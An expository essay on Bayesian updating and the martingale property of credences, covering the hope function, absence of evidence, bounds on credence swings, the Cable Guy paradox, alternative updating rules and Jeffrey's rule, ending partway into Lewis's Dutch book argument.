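*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) uses a lost letter to study how people revise their hopes. Your assistant puts your letters in your desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, each equally likely to hold the letter, so each has a probability of 0.1. You open the first drawer.

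There is a 10% chance that you find the letter, which raises your credence that it is in the desk from 0.80 to 1. There is a 90% chance that the drawer is empty. The other seven drawers then hold 0.7 of the remaining 0.9 probability, so your credence falls to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9), which is 0.80.

You can therefore be 90% confident that your credence is about to fall. This doesn't justify lowering it in advance, because the unlikely rise is nine times as large as the likely fall. The table shows a search that keeps failing.

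| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the search gets this far without success | Credence that the letter is in the desk | Credence that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | |

The average stays at 0.80 however far ahead you look. After four drawers, there is a 40% chance that you will have found the letter and your credence will be 1, and a 60% chance that your credence will be 0.67. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.80. Your credence will probably fall when you open the first drawer, but after all eight there is an 80% chance that it will have risen to 1.

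Meanwhile, your credence that the letter is in the next drawer rises with each failure. For the second drawer, it starts at 0.1, and there is a 90% chance that opening the first will raise it to about 0.11. Here too, the average stays at your present credence of 0.1, because there is a 10% chance that you find the letter in the first drawer and your credence in the second drops to zero.

Falk and colleagues gave versions of this problem, and a similar one about a late bus, to 61 students. None of those who gave numbers got all three right, and only 12 students said the desk became less likely while the next drawer became more likely. Two thirds of the answers wrongly kept either the probability for the whole desk or the probability for each drawer fixed. Either mistake makes your average future credence differ from your present credence of 0.80. If you keep the desk at 0.80 after an empty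 drawer, the average is 0.82. If you keep each remaining drawer at 0.10, the desk drops to 0.70 and the average is 0.73.

A student in Jerusalem who solved the problem imagined ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two elsewhere. After one drawer turns out to be empty, seven of the nine remaining places are in the desk, which gives a probability of 7/9, or about 0.78. When Falk and colleagues redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 of 54 new students answered correctly. None of the 54 then solved the bus problem, although the same method works for it.

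They also discuss a scene from a Graham Greene novel in which the host offers six guests a barrel of six Christmas crackers. He says that five hold large checks and the sixth holds a bomb, though this may be a hoax. One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be so good again. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real. Each cracker then has a 1/12 chance of exploding. If the first five are harmless, the risk for the sixth guest rises to 1/7, so the guest who rushed is right that the danger grows. But there is only a 7/12 chance that the game gets that far without an explosion, so at the start the last guest's risk is 7/12 × 1/7 = 1/12, the same as everyone else's.

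### Small likely gains and large unlikely losses

When a credence has risen steadily, further rises can seem certain. Metodiev and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a process that produces successes and failures. Under the first, the chance of success is exactly 1/2. Under the second, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally plausible. They start with a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis. After five successes in a row, their credence in the second has risen to 0.84.

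Another success now has a probability of 0.80 and would raise your credence in the second hypothesis by about 0.06, to 0.90. A failure has a probability of 0.20 and would lower it by about 0.24, to 0.60. The rise is four times as probable as the fall but a quarter of the size, so the average change is zero. The run of successes has made further support for the hypothesis more probable but less informative, because you already expect it.

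The only restriction on your possible future credences is that they average to your present one. Liang shows that for any set of posteriors that averages to your prior, someone could design an experiment that produces it. Suppose you give a hypothesis a credence of 1/3 and want a test with a 1/3 chance of refuting it and a 2/3 chance of raising it to 1/2. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible credences of 0 and 1/2 average to 1/3, so such a test is possible. It has to come out positive every time if the hypothesis is true and half the time if the hypothesis is false.

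### When absence is evidence

If you will either observe E or fail to observe it, the balance takes a simple form:

P(E) × rise after E = P(not E) × fall after not-E.

So if observing E would raise your credence, failing to observe it must lower your credence. This follows from the likelihoods too. A manager who suspects an employee of theft may think that a guilty person would be nervous with probability 0.7 and calm with probability 0.3. For both behaviors to count toward guilt, an innocent person would have to be nervous with probability below 0.7 and calm with probability below 0.3, but then the two probabilities couldn't add up to 1. So if the manager takes nervousness as a sign of guilt, calm has to count as a sign of innocence. With more than two possible observations, the rule is only that if one of them would raise your credence, at least one other must lower it.

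The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false as a general rule, although the absence may be very weak evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a fox lives in the woods behind your house. If one does, you have a 2% chance of seeing it on any given evening, and if none does, you won't see one. One evening without seeing a fox lowers your credence only from 50% to 49.5%. A hundred such evenings lower it to about 12%, if the chance of a sighting on one evening doesn't depend on the others. If you never looked out of the window, you had no chance of seeing a fox, so not seeing one doesn't change your credence.

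The balance applies to changes in credence, not to weights of evidence. A positive mammogram raises the probability of cancer by 8.2 percentage points, and a negative one lowers it by 0.9. Yet the two results are almost equally strong evidence, at 3.3 bits for cancer and 3.2 bits against. The negative result changes the credence less because the credence was already close to zero.

### How far a credence can rise

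If your credence in something is 1%, there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%, and at most a 2% chance that it will ever reach 50%. In general, the chance that a credence will ever grow k-fold is at most 1/k.

To see why, start with a single update, and let q be the chance that it multiplies your credence by k or more. Those cases contribute at least q × k × prior to the average. The other cases contribute at least zero, because a credence is never negative. Since the average equals the prior, q × k is at most 1.

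To cover your whole future, suppose you stop updating the first time your credence reaches k times its present value. Each update up to that point leaves the average unchanged, and your credence stays fixed afterwards, so the average still equals your prior however many observations you allow. The argument for a single update then applies again. Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, uses the same stopping method to prove that if you update in separate steps, you can't be certain that your credence will at some point be higher than it is now. If you were certain, you could plan to stop as soon as it rose above its present value, and your average credence at the stopping point would then be higher than your present one.

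The missing letter shows that the limit can't be any lower. A rise from 0.80 to 1 is a factor of 1.25, so its chance is at most 1/1.25, or 0.8, which is exactly the chance that a full search finds the letter. The positive mammogram comes close to the limit. It multiplies the probability of cancer by 9.2, so its chance is at most 10.9%, and its actual chance is 9.8%.

The same limit applies to a falling credence, because the opposite hypothesis becomes more probable. If you are 99% sure of something, you give its negation 1%. If you fell to 90%, your credence in the negation would rise tenfold, to 10%, so there is at most a 10% chance that you will ever become that doubtful.

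The same limit makes repeated swings improbable. If your credence is 0.2, the chance that it ever reaches 0.8 is at most 1/4. If it does, your credence in the negation is then 0.2, so the chance of your original credence falling back to 0.2 is again at most 1/4. Denain and Steinhardt calculate that the probability of ten or more such crossings is below one in a million. They suggest using this to identify unreliable forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, since a series that keeps swinging between extremes is unlikely to be well calibrated.

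Your credence must therefore approach some limit in the long run, a result called the martingale convergence theorem. If it didn't, it would keep crossing some gap forever. Even for a gap as narrow as the one from 0.50 to 0.51, each further crossing has a probability of at most about 0.98, and multiplying 0.98 by itself enough times gives a number as close to zero as you like. The chance of infinitely many crossings is therefore zero for every gap. The limit doesn't have to be 0 or 1. For example, if someone shows you the same mammogram every day, your credence settles immediately at 9%.

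### Expecting to learn the truth

You can expect evidence to bring your credence closer to the truth without expecting it to rise or fall on average, because you don't know whether the hypothesis is true. Here is the average probability of cancer after a mammogram, first for women who have cancer and then for women who don't.

| | Share of women | Average probability of cancer after the test |
|---|---|---|
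| Has cancer | 1% | 8.3% |
| Does not have cancer | 99% | 0.93% |
| All women | 100% | 1% |

On average, the test moves credences in the right direction for both groups. A woman who doesn't know which group she is in has to average over both, so her expected credence after the test is still 1%.

This works for any hypothesis. If H is true, each observation occurs with probability P(E|H) instead of P(E). By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these probabilities is the same as the ratio of posterior to prior, so the observations that raise your credence in H become more frequent by the same factor as they raise it. Your average posterior if H is true is then

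average of (posterior²) / prior,

where the average on top uses your ordinary weights, P(E). The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of their average, which here is the prior squared. So if H is true, your average posterior is at least as high as your prior, and it is higher unless none of the possible observations would change your credence.

Even then, your credence may be more likely to fall than to rise. If the letter is in the desk, the first drawer you open is empty seven times out of eight, and your credence that it's there drops to 0.78. The other time, you find the letter and your credence rises to 1. The average is 0.806, slightly above the 0.80 you started with, even though your credence usually moves away from the truth.

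There is also a fair game inside the true hypothesis. If it generates the observations, the likelihood ratio of a false hypothesis to the true one averages 1. To calculate the average, you multiply each ratio, P(E|false) / P(E|true), by P(E|true). The denominator cancels, and the likelihoods of the false hypothesis sum to 1. (The average is below 1 if the false hypothesis gave some probability to observations that the true one rules out.)

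Good's example of a fair die that you suspect of being loaded shows how this can be true while you still learn. Each six doubles the odds of loading, and each other face multiplies them by 0.8. Since the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 0.8, which is 1. But each throw lowers the log odds of loading by 0.1 bits on average, so after 100 throws the odds have typically fallen by a factor of about 1,100. The average factor is still 1 because a few improbable sequences with many sixes would produce enormous ratios. The argument for the 1/k limit also applies to the likelihood ratio, so there is at most a 5% chance that the evidence ever favors loading by 20 to 1, however long you keep throwing the die.

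Liang uses a similar calculation to show that credences can converge on the truth as well as stabilize. Suppose each observation points to the correct one of two hypotheses with probability 0.6. Out of 100 observations, you would expect about 60 to point the right way and 40 the wrong way. Each of the 20 extra correct observations multiplies the true hypothesis's odds by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by about 3,300, enough to raise your credence in it from 1% to 97%. With more observations, the surplus keeps growing and your credence approaches 1.

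Doob's 1949 theorem extends this to any number of hypotheses, if the observations are independent once you know which hypothesis is true and no two hypotheses predict the same pattern of observations. Your credence will then concentrate on the truth with probability 1, except perhaps when the truth lies in a set of hypotheses to which you gave a prior of zero. Liang warns that if you are certain some quantity is exactly zero, you gave every other value a prior of zero, so the theorem holds trivially even if you are wrong and never learn anything.

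Blackwell and Dubins (1962) later proved that if two people with different priors agree about which events have zero probability and see the same observations, they will eventually give nearly the same probabilities to everything that could happen next.

### The Cable Guy

The philosopher Alan Hájek published a puzzle in 2005 that seems to violate this equality. A cable installer will come to your house at some point after 8 a.m. and before 4 p.m., and you consider every time equally likely, so your credence that he comes in the morning is 0.5. However early he comes, there will be a moment after 8 when he hasn't yet arrived. At that moment you will have ruled out a little of the morning and none of the afternoon, so your credence in a morning arrival will be below 0.5. You are certain this will happen, so it seems you should lower your credence now.

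Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, show that the average is still 0.5 at any time you choose in advance. At 10 a.m., for example, there is a 25% chance that the cable guy has already come, in which case your credence that he comes in the morning is 1. Otherwise, two hours of the morning and four of the afternoon remain, so your credence is 1/3. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3, or 0.5.

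| Time | Chance that he has come | Credence in the morning if he hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | 0.002 | 0.499 |
| 9:00 | 0.125 | 0.43 |
| 10:00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 11:00 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| Noon | 0.5 | 0 |

Your credence is sure to be lower at some moment, but you can't name that moment beforehand. It could be 8:01, or it might have to be a fraction of a second after 8, depending on when he comes. You also can't name a credence below 0.5 that you are sure to reach. To fall to 0.4, for instance, you have to be still waiting at 9:20, which has a probability of 0.83. That is the highest probability allowed by the limit on how far credences can rise, because your credence that he will come in the afternoon would have to grow from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of 1.2, and 1/1.2 is 0.83. Smaller falls have probabilities closer to 1, but no fall of a specific size is certain.

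The certainty of a fall also depends on updating continuously. If you checked the door once a minute, there would be a 1 in 480 chance that he came in the first minute, and your credence that he would come in the morning would go straight from 0.5 to 1. Otherwise, your first update would be a fall of about 0.001. Pruss points out that his theorem rules out a certain fall for anyone who updates in separate steps like this.

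Hájek presented the puzzle as a choice between bets. If you bet on the morning at even odds, you are certain to wish at some point that you had bet on the afternoon, while if you bet on the afternoon you may never regret it. That seems to favor the afternoon, although both bets have the same chance of winning. Kierland and colleagues reply that you have to consider how much regret to expect, as well as whether you will feel any. Just after 8 the regret is tiny. At any fixed time, if you weight each possible amount of regret or gladness by its probability, the two bets are equally good.

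Rowbottom and Baumann (2008), in *To Thine Own Self Be Untrue*, make the same point by reversing the order of the evidence. Suppose you are away all day, and the next morning a neighbor hands you a clock that runs backward from 4 p.m. to 8 a.m. and rings when it shows the time the installer came. You are certain that your credence that he came in the afternoon will fall before the clock rings, so avoiding certain regret means betting on the morning. But the clock's direction can't affect when he came, because he has already come.

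Hájek agreed that the two bets are equally good, but he still found it puzzling that you can rationally bet on the morning while knowing that a better-informed future self will wish you hadn't. Rowbottom and Baumann answered that half the time this future self will be wrong, because the installer will still come before noon.

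## Which changes to the rule break this balance?

Suppose a friend picks a coin that is either two-headed or fair and tosses it once. You give each hypothesis a credence of 1/2. Heads is certain if the coin is two-headed and has probability 1/2 if it is fair, so your overall probability of heads is 3/4. By Bayes' rule, your credence that the coin is two-headed rises to 2/3 after heads and drops to 0 after tails. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, which is your original credence.

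You could penalize a hypothesis only when the observation refutes it, by replacing every likelihood above zero with 1. You could also square the likelihoods or take their square roots. In each case you would still multiply by the priors and rescale so that your credences add up to 1.

| Rule | Likelihood of heads used (two-headed, fair) | Sum of products for heads | Two-headed after heads | Two-headed after tails | Average |
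|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalize only refuted hypotheses | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Square the likelihoods | 1 and 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Take square roots | 1 and 0.71 | 0.854 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.44 |

None of the altered rules keeps the average at 1/2. After heads, Bayes' rule divides by 0.75, and averaging then multiplies by 0.75, the chance of heads, so the two cancel. If you square the likelihoods, you divide by 0.625 instead, but averaging still multiplies by 0.75. The average becomes 0.5 × 0.75/0.625, or 0.6.

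Other powers don't help. The average climbs from 0.375 for powers close to zero to 0.75 for very large ones, and it passes through 0.5 only at a power of 1. (A power close to zero turns every likelihood except zero into almost 1, which is why that end of the range matches the rule that penalizes only refuted hypotheses.)

### Learning too little or too much

If you penalize only refuted hypotheses, you learn nothing from heads. After twenty heads in a row, your credence that the coin is two-headed would still be 1/2, while Bayes' rule would put the odds at about a million to one in favor. Because tails can still lower that credence but heads can't raise it, your average future credence falls as you plan more tosses. For ten tosses it is about 0.25.

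Squaring the likelihoods is overreaction, because it counts one toss as two. After one head it gives 0.8, the same as Bayes' rule gives after two. Taking square roots is underreaction, because it gives heads a weight of half a bit instead of one. Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, studies both as members of one family, in which a power above 1 overweights the evidence and a power below 1 underweights it.

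Overreaction can move you away from the truth on average. Suppose a coin is two-headed, you are already 90% sure of it, and a witness who is right 80% of the time tells you which coin it is. Under Bayes' rule, your average credence in the truth afterwards is 0.917. If you square the likelihoods, it is 0.867, because a correct report raises your credence from 0.90 to only 0.99, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.36. Cripps shows that people who update this way still converge on the truth if they keep collecting evidence, even though a single report can lower their average credence in it.

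The witness example also shows that a bad rule can pass the test by luck. If you start at 1/2 and square the likelihoods, you end at 0.94 or 0.06 with equal chances, so the average is still 1/2. But if you start at 0.2, the average rises to 0.27. A rule has the martingale property only if the balance holds for every prior and every set of possible observations.

### Softening the likelihoods on purpose

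Statisticians often use powers below 1 deliberately, usually because they suspect that none of their hypotheses is true, which is called misspecification. For example, suppose your friend tells you twice about the same coin toss, which came up heads, and you mistake it for two tosses. Using the full likelihoods twice gives you a probability of 0.8. Using their square roots twice gives you 2/3, which is the right answer for one toss. A suitable power below 1 can compensate for evidence that is less informative than your model implies.

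McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, examine a wider family of such methods. You choose a loss, which is any score for how badly a hypothesis fits the data, and multiply each prior by

e^(−η × loss),

where η is a number called the learning rate. If the loss is the surprisal, measured with natural logarithms instead of base 2, a learning rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule and a learning rate of 1/2 gives the square-root rule. The attraction is that you can choose a loss that suits your purpose, even when you have no likelihoods that you trust.

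McAlinn and Takanashi argue that the result of updating with altered likelihoods is generally no longer a credence. They interpret it as a set of weights for choosing among actions or predictions. It is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if multiplying the altered likelihoods by a factor that depends on the observation alone can give genuine probabilities under every hypothesis.

With only the two coins, the square-root rule is Bayes' rule for someone who believes that the "fair" coin lands heads 71% of the time. The square roots of the probabilities of heads and tails are 1 and 0 for the two-headed coin, and 0.71 and 0.71 for the fair one. Multiplying the tails figures by 0.41 leaves the two-headed coin at 1 and 0 and changes the fair coin to 0.71 and 0.29. If there might also be a third coin that lands heads 80% of the time, no such reinterpretation exists. Its square roots are 0.89 and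 0.45, and after the second is multiplied by 0.41, they add up to 1.08 instead of 1.

You also lose Bayes factors between whole sets of hypotheses. In ordinary updating, the sum of the products is the probability that a set of hypotheses gave to the data, so you can compare it with the sum for a rival set. But if you add 10 to every hypothesis's loss, the rescaled weights stay the same, while at a learning rate of 1 the sum shrinks by a factor of about 22,000. You have no basis for choosing between the two sums. You have to calibrate the learning rate some other way, because the probabilities don't fix it as they do in Bayes' rule. You can still process the data in batches or all at once and get the same answer.

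You can also soften likelihoods and still follow Bayes' rule. Suppose you learn the result of the toss only from a friend. You think there is an 80% chance that she reports it honestly and a 20% chance that she says "heads" or "tails" at random. If the coin is two-headed, the probability that she says "heads" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If it is fair, the probability is 0.5. Your credence in the two-headed coin becomes 0.64 after "heads" and 0.17 after "tails." You expect to hear "heads" with probability 0.7, so the weighted average of these two credences is 0.5, which is the credence you started with. Someone who trusted your friend completely would expect "heads" with probability 0.75, calculate an average of 0.52, and wrongly conclude that you were breaking the rule.

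Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, prove that you get this kind of mixture if you drop only the requirement that only likelihood ratios matter and keep all their other conditions for Bayesian updating. For the blue oysters, it didn't matter how rare blue shells were, as long as they were twice as common among empty oysters. Rarity does matter if you doubt the source, because a report that would be very rare from an honest source suggests that the source is not honest. Noor and Yang's example is an email from someone at work asking you for money.

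### Altered rules that keep the balance

Some rules other than Bayes' rule also preserve your average credence. The simplest is never to update. If you stay at 1/2 however the coin lands, your average credence is 1/2.

You can also move halfway from your prior to the Bayesian posterior. After heads you go from 1/2 to 0.583, which is halfway to 2/3. After tails you go to 0.25, which is halfway to 0. The average is 0.75 × 0.583 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 1/2 again. The economists Epstein, Noor and Sandroni proposed a model of this kind in 2010, with any fraction in place of a half. The balance holds for every fraction because the priors and the Bayesian posteriors both average to the prior, so any fixed mixture of them does too. (Going more than the whole way would represent overreaction, but with this coin it would give you a negative credence after tails.)

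The halfway rule is clearly flawed, because after tails it leaves you with a credence of 0.25 that the coin is two-headed, even though a two-headed coin can't land tails. In a later version of his paper, *Divisible Updating*, Cripps (2020) describes an even stranger rule that swaps the likelihoods of two hypotheses. With our coin, your credence that it is two-headed would become 1/3 after heads and 1 after tails, so you would become certain of the hypothesis on seeing the one result that rules it out. The average is still 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1/2, but this balance depends on the prior. If you started at 0.8, the average would be 0.7.

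The later version also proves that any rule with the martingale property gives the same results as Bayes' rule with misstated likelihoods. The misstated likelihoods must give every observation the same overall probability as the real ones. The halfway rule gives the same results as Bayes' rule for someone who thinks a two-headed coin lands heads 87.5% of the time and a fair one 62.5%, which average to the correct 75%. If you never update, you act as though both coins land heads 75% of the time.

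The halfway figures would be right if you were equally likely to see your friend's toss or a toss of an unrelated coin that lands heads 75% of the time. But if you know you saw your friend's coin, you have no reason to use them. Balance for one hypothesis therefore shows only that your updates fit some set of likelihoods, which may not be the ones you accept. *Martingale Score* (2025), which proposes a test of reasoning in language models, calls the martingale property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. This needs qualifying, because the halfway rule has that property even though its updates don't fit the likelihoods you accept.

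### When the balance does imply Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the only rule that keeps this balance for every proposition, including propositions about what you will observe, and also makes you certain of what you observed.

Take a hypothesis H and an observation E with a probability above zero, and apply the balance to the proposition "H and E."

1. Your present credence in "H and E" must equal the average of your later credences in it, some of which you will hold after observing E and the others after observing something else.
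2. If you observe E, you become certain of E, so your credence in "H and E" is the same as your new credence in H.
3. If you observe something else, you become certain that E is false, so your credence in "H and E" is zero.
4. Only the first case contributes to the average, so P(H and E) = P(E) × your new credence in H after E.
5. Dividing by P(E), your new credence in H is P(H and E)/P(E). Since P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E|H), this is Bayes' rule.

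With the coin, your current credence in "two-headed and heads" is 1/2, because a two-headed coin always lands heads. Dividing this by the 3/4 chance of heads gives 2/3. The next table shows why never updating and updating only halfway both fail. In the table, you apply each rule to the two hypotheses about the coin but become certain of how it landed.

| Proposition | Present credence | Average later credence if you never update | Average later credence if you go halfway |
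|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed and heads | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| Fair and heads | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Fair and tails | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Two-headed and tails | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

For both rules, the averages for "two-headed" still add up to 1/2, so you can see the errors only if you split the hypothesis by how the coin lands. The clearest error is in the last row, where on average you will later give some credence to a two-headed coin landing tails, even though you already know that's impossible.

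Both rules can avoid these errors if you don't become certain how the coin landed. If you also move only halfway in your credence about the toss, seeing heads raises your credence in heads from 0.75 to 0.875, and the balance holds for every proposition in the table. So the martingale property allows stubbornness, as long as you are equally stubborn about the observation.

### Dividing up the evidence

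Cripps reaches Bayes' rule without considering propositions such as "H and E." His main condition, divisibility, requires that you end with the same credences whether you take in your evidence all at once or in pieces.

He uses the example of a bus stop to show that the halfway rule violates this condition. You don't know whether buses on your route are frequent or infrequent, and each period without a bus counts against their being frequent. Suppose a bus arrives in any ten-minute period with probability 0.8 on a frequent route and 0.2 on an infrequent one, and you start with a credence of 1/2 in each. You wait fifty minutes without seeing a bus, moving halfway to the Bayesian posterior after every ten minutes. Your credence that the route is frequent falls to 0.35, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and finally 0.06.

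Someone else with the same prior arrives as you are giving up and learns from you that no bus has come for fifty minutes. The Bayesian posterior is about 0.001, so moving halfway there from 1/2 leaves them at 0.25. You both have the same prior, evidence and rule, but you reach different conclusions because you updated five times and they updated once. Updating in pieces doesn't always lead to the lower credence. If you had both started at 0.9 and only twenty minutes had passed, you would be at 0.645 and the new arrival at 0.63.

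Cripps argues that waiting and updating once doesn't solve the problem, because evidence often arrives in pieces or from several sources, and a rule that isn't divisible can undermine other principles you hold. Suppose two witnesses are each right 80% of the time, and one says the coin is fair while the other says it is two-headed. This pair of statements is equally probable under both hypotheses, so updating on both at once leaves your credence unchanged, as it should. But if you apply the halfway rule to each statement in turn, starting with "fair", your credence that the coin is two-headed goes from 0.5 to 0.35 and then to 0.516. If the witnesses speak in the opposite order, it ends at 0.484.

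Someone who controls what you learn and wants to influence you could also take advantage of this. In *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, Yang and Yang (2026) consider rules that systematically distort the Bayesian posterior. They show that unless such a rule is divisible, there is some aim for which that person does better by releasing information in stages. If the rule is divisible, a single release works just as well.

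Raising the likelihoods to a power is a divisible rule. If you square them and see two heads, you reach 0.94 whether you update on both at once or one at a time. Cripps's theorem describes what all divisible rules have in common if they meet a few further conditions. Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis must leave your credences unchanged, and the names of the possible observations must not matter. Your credences must also change continuously with the evidence, and exactly one strength of evidence must lead to each possible set of final credences. Cripps considers only observations that are possible under every hypothesis, so no observation can refute a hypothesis outright.

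Under these conditions, you can carry out any divisible rule by transforming your credences, applying Bayes' rule, and reversing the transformation. Suppose your odds that the coin is two-headed are 4 to 1, it lands heads, and your rule squares the likelihoods. Your new odds are 16 to 1, where Bayes' rule would have given 8 to 1. You can also reach 16 to 1 by taking the square root of your original odds (2 to 1), doubling them by Bayes' rule (4 to 1), and squaring the result.

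Bayes' rule adds the weight of evidence to your log-odds, and the sum is the same however you group the terms. A divisible rule must also give the same result however the evidence is grouped, and it can do so only by adding the weight of evidence on some scale, though not necessarily the log-odds scale.

Cripps then proves that if you also require the martingale property, the transformation can't make any difference, and the rule is Bayes' rule. The powers and the halfway rule each meet only one of the two requirements, divisibility for the powers and balance for the halfway rule. Never updating meets both, since you stay at 1/2 however the evidence is divided, but it is excluded by the condition that sufficiently strong evidence could take you to any credence.

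The later version of the paper replaces the martingale property with a weaker condition, which requires only that your present credences be some weighted average of your possible later ones, with any weights. It shows that this is enough if there are at least three hypotheses, you treat conclusive evidence as conclusive, and the rule is divisible and continuous as before. With two hypotheses, the condition rules out very little. For example, if you square the likelihoods for the coin, your possible later credences of 0.8 and 0 average to 1/2 if you give heads a weight of 0.625 instead of 0.75.

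With three hypotheses, a single set of weights has to balance your credence in each one. If you had squared the likelihoods on the wet morning, you would need a 38% chance of wet pavement to balance your credence in rain and a 46% chance to balance your credence in the street cleaner, so no single forecast for the pavement could balance both.

### A uniqueness theorem that assumes Bayes' rule

Metodiev and colleagues also prove that the martingale property, which they call the principle of redundant reflection, singles out Bayes' rule. Suppose your friend tosses the coin twice. You might learn the exact sequence, or only the coarser information that there was at least one head. They assume that you use Bayes' rule for the coarser information. They also require your credence after learning it to equal the average of the credences you would have had after each exact sequence compatible with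 it. Bayes' rule is then the only rule for exact observations that meets this requirement, apart from differences that have probability zero.

Suppose two rules both meet the requirement, and consider all the exact observations after which the first rule gives H a higher credence than the second. "One of these observations occurred" is coarse information, so the two rules must give H the same average credence across the collection. But the first rule gives H a higher credence after every observation in it, so the collection must have probability zero. The same argument works with the rules reversed, so the two rules agree except on observations with total probability zero.

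Metodiev and colleagues acknowledge that they assume Bayes' rule. They say this isn't circular, because they show that no alternative set of credences satisfies the principle once you update by Bayes' rule. But for a coin, the assumption already contains the conclusion. The theorem lets you take any event as the coarse information, including the coin landing heads. Only one exact observation is compatible with that event, so the average has a single term, and the requirement is just that your credence after heads is the one Bayes' rule gives.

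The theorem is more useful when the observation is continuous, such as an exact temperature. Each exact reading then has probability zero, so applying Bayes' rule in its basic form would mean dividing by zero. The theorem shows how your credences after learning ranges of temperature determine your credences after learning an exact reading. This extends Bayes' rule from ranges to exact readings, but it gives no independent reason to adopt the rule.

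Metodiev and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to updating rules other than Bayes' rule. If you assume the halfway rule for coarse information, the same proof singles out the halfway rule for exact observations. By contrast, the proof that uses "H and E" assumes no updating rule, only that you become certain of what you observed.

### When you aren't certain what you saw

You sometimes lack that certainty. Suppose you glimpse the coin in dim light after it lands and are 90% confident that it shows heads. You can't set your credence in the two-headed coin to 2/3, because you might have misread the coin.

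The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in work that began with his 1957 dissertation. He was arguing against the view of C. I. Lewis, whose slogan was "No probability without certainty." If q is your new credence in E, Jeffrey's rule gives

new credence in H = q × P(H|E) + (1 − q) × P(H|not E).

For the coin, this is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.6. If q is 1 or 0, you get Bayes' rule.

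*Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) describes the same change one possibility at a time. When your credence in heads rises from 0.75 to 0.9, you multiply your credence in every possibility where the coin landed heads by 0.9/0.75. "Two-headed and heads" goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and "fair and heads" goes from 0.25 to 0.3. Their ratio stays at 2 to 1 because the glimpse gave you information about how the coin landed and no further information about which coin it was.

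Jeffrey's rule determines how a change in your credence in heads affects your other credences, but it doesn't restrict the change itself. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, points out that following the rule therefore doesn't guarantee the martingale property. Suppose you know that however the coin lands, your glimpse will leave you either 80% or 95% confident of heads. By Jeffrey's rule, your credence in the two-headed coin will then be 0.53 or 0.63. You are certain that it will rise above 1/2, even though you will apply the rule correctly either way.

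You also have to assume that your credence in heads is balanced. Suppose the glimpse has a 75% chance of leaving you 90% confident of heads and a 25% chance of leaving you 30% confident. The average is 0.75, your present credence. Your credence in the two-headed coin then becomes 0.6 or 0.2, which average to 1/2 with the same weights. This works in general because Jeffrey's rule makes your new credence in the two-headed coin 2/3 of your new credence in heads, so if one is balanced, the other must be too.

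Skyrms also shows when the balance requires you to use Jeffrey's rule. Suppose you glimpse the coin today, and tomorrow your friend tells you for certain how it landed. If you learn only how it landed from the glimpse and the announcement, your credence tomorrow that the coin is two-headed will be 2/3 if it landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. The balance then requires your credence after the glimpse to be the average of these, weighted by how confident the glimpse left you in heads and in tails, which is Jeffrey's rule. But if the glimpse also gave you some idea of what was on the coin's other side, tomorrow's credences would no longer be 2/3 and 0, and the argument would fail. Bayes' rule depends on a similar assumption, that you learned E and nothing more.

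Jeffrey's rule can also give the same results as the halfway rule. If seeing heads raises your credence in heads only from 0.75 to 0.875, Jeffrey's rule gives the two-headed coin 0.583. If seeing tails lowers it only from 0.75 to 0.375, the two-headed coin gets 0.25. These results would be reasonable for someone who saw the coin so poorly that a glimpse of tails still left a 37.5% chance of heads.

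## Is it irrational to expect your own credence to move?

If you will update by Bayes' rule, the average of your possible future credences equals your present one, but the laws of probability don't require you to update that way. You could follow one of the altered rules, or expect to get drunk and follow no rule. Philosophers have two main arguments against planning to depart from Bayes' rule, one about bets and one about accuracy.

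### Lewis's bets

David Lewis set out the betting argument in a 1972 course handout. In *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis, 2010, online edition), he recalls thinking that the argument was already well known, but he couldn't find it in print. Paul Teller published it with Lewis's permission in 1973. The argument relies on a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by your own credences but together guarantee that you lose money. For example, if your credence in something is 1/2, you should be willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is true.

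Suppose again that your friend's coin is either two-headed or fair, that you give each hypothesis a credence of 1/2, and that you lower your credence in a hypothesis only when an observation refutes it. If the coin lands heads, you will stay at 1/2, although your current credence in "two-headed" given heads is 2/3. A bookie who knows this can make you the following offers (in dollars).

1. Before the toss, he sells you a ticket that pays 1 if the coin is two-headed. Your credence in that is 1/2, so you pay 1/2.
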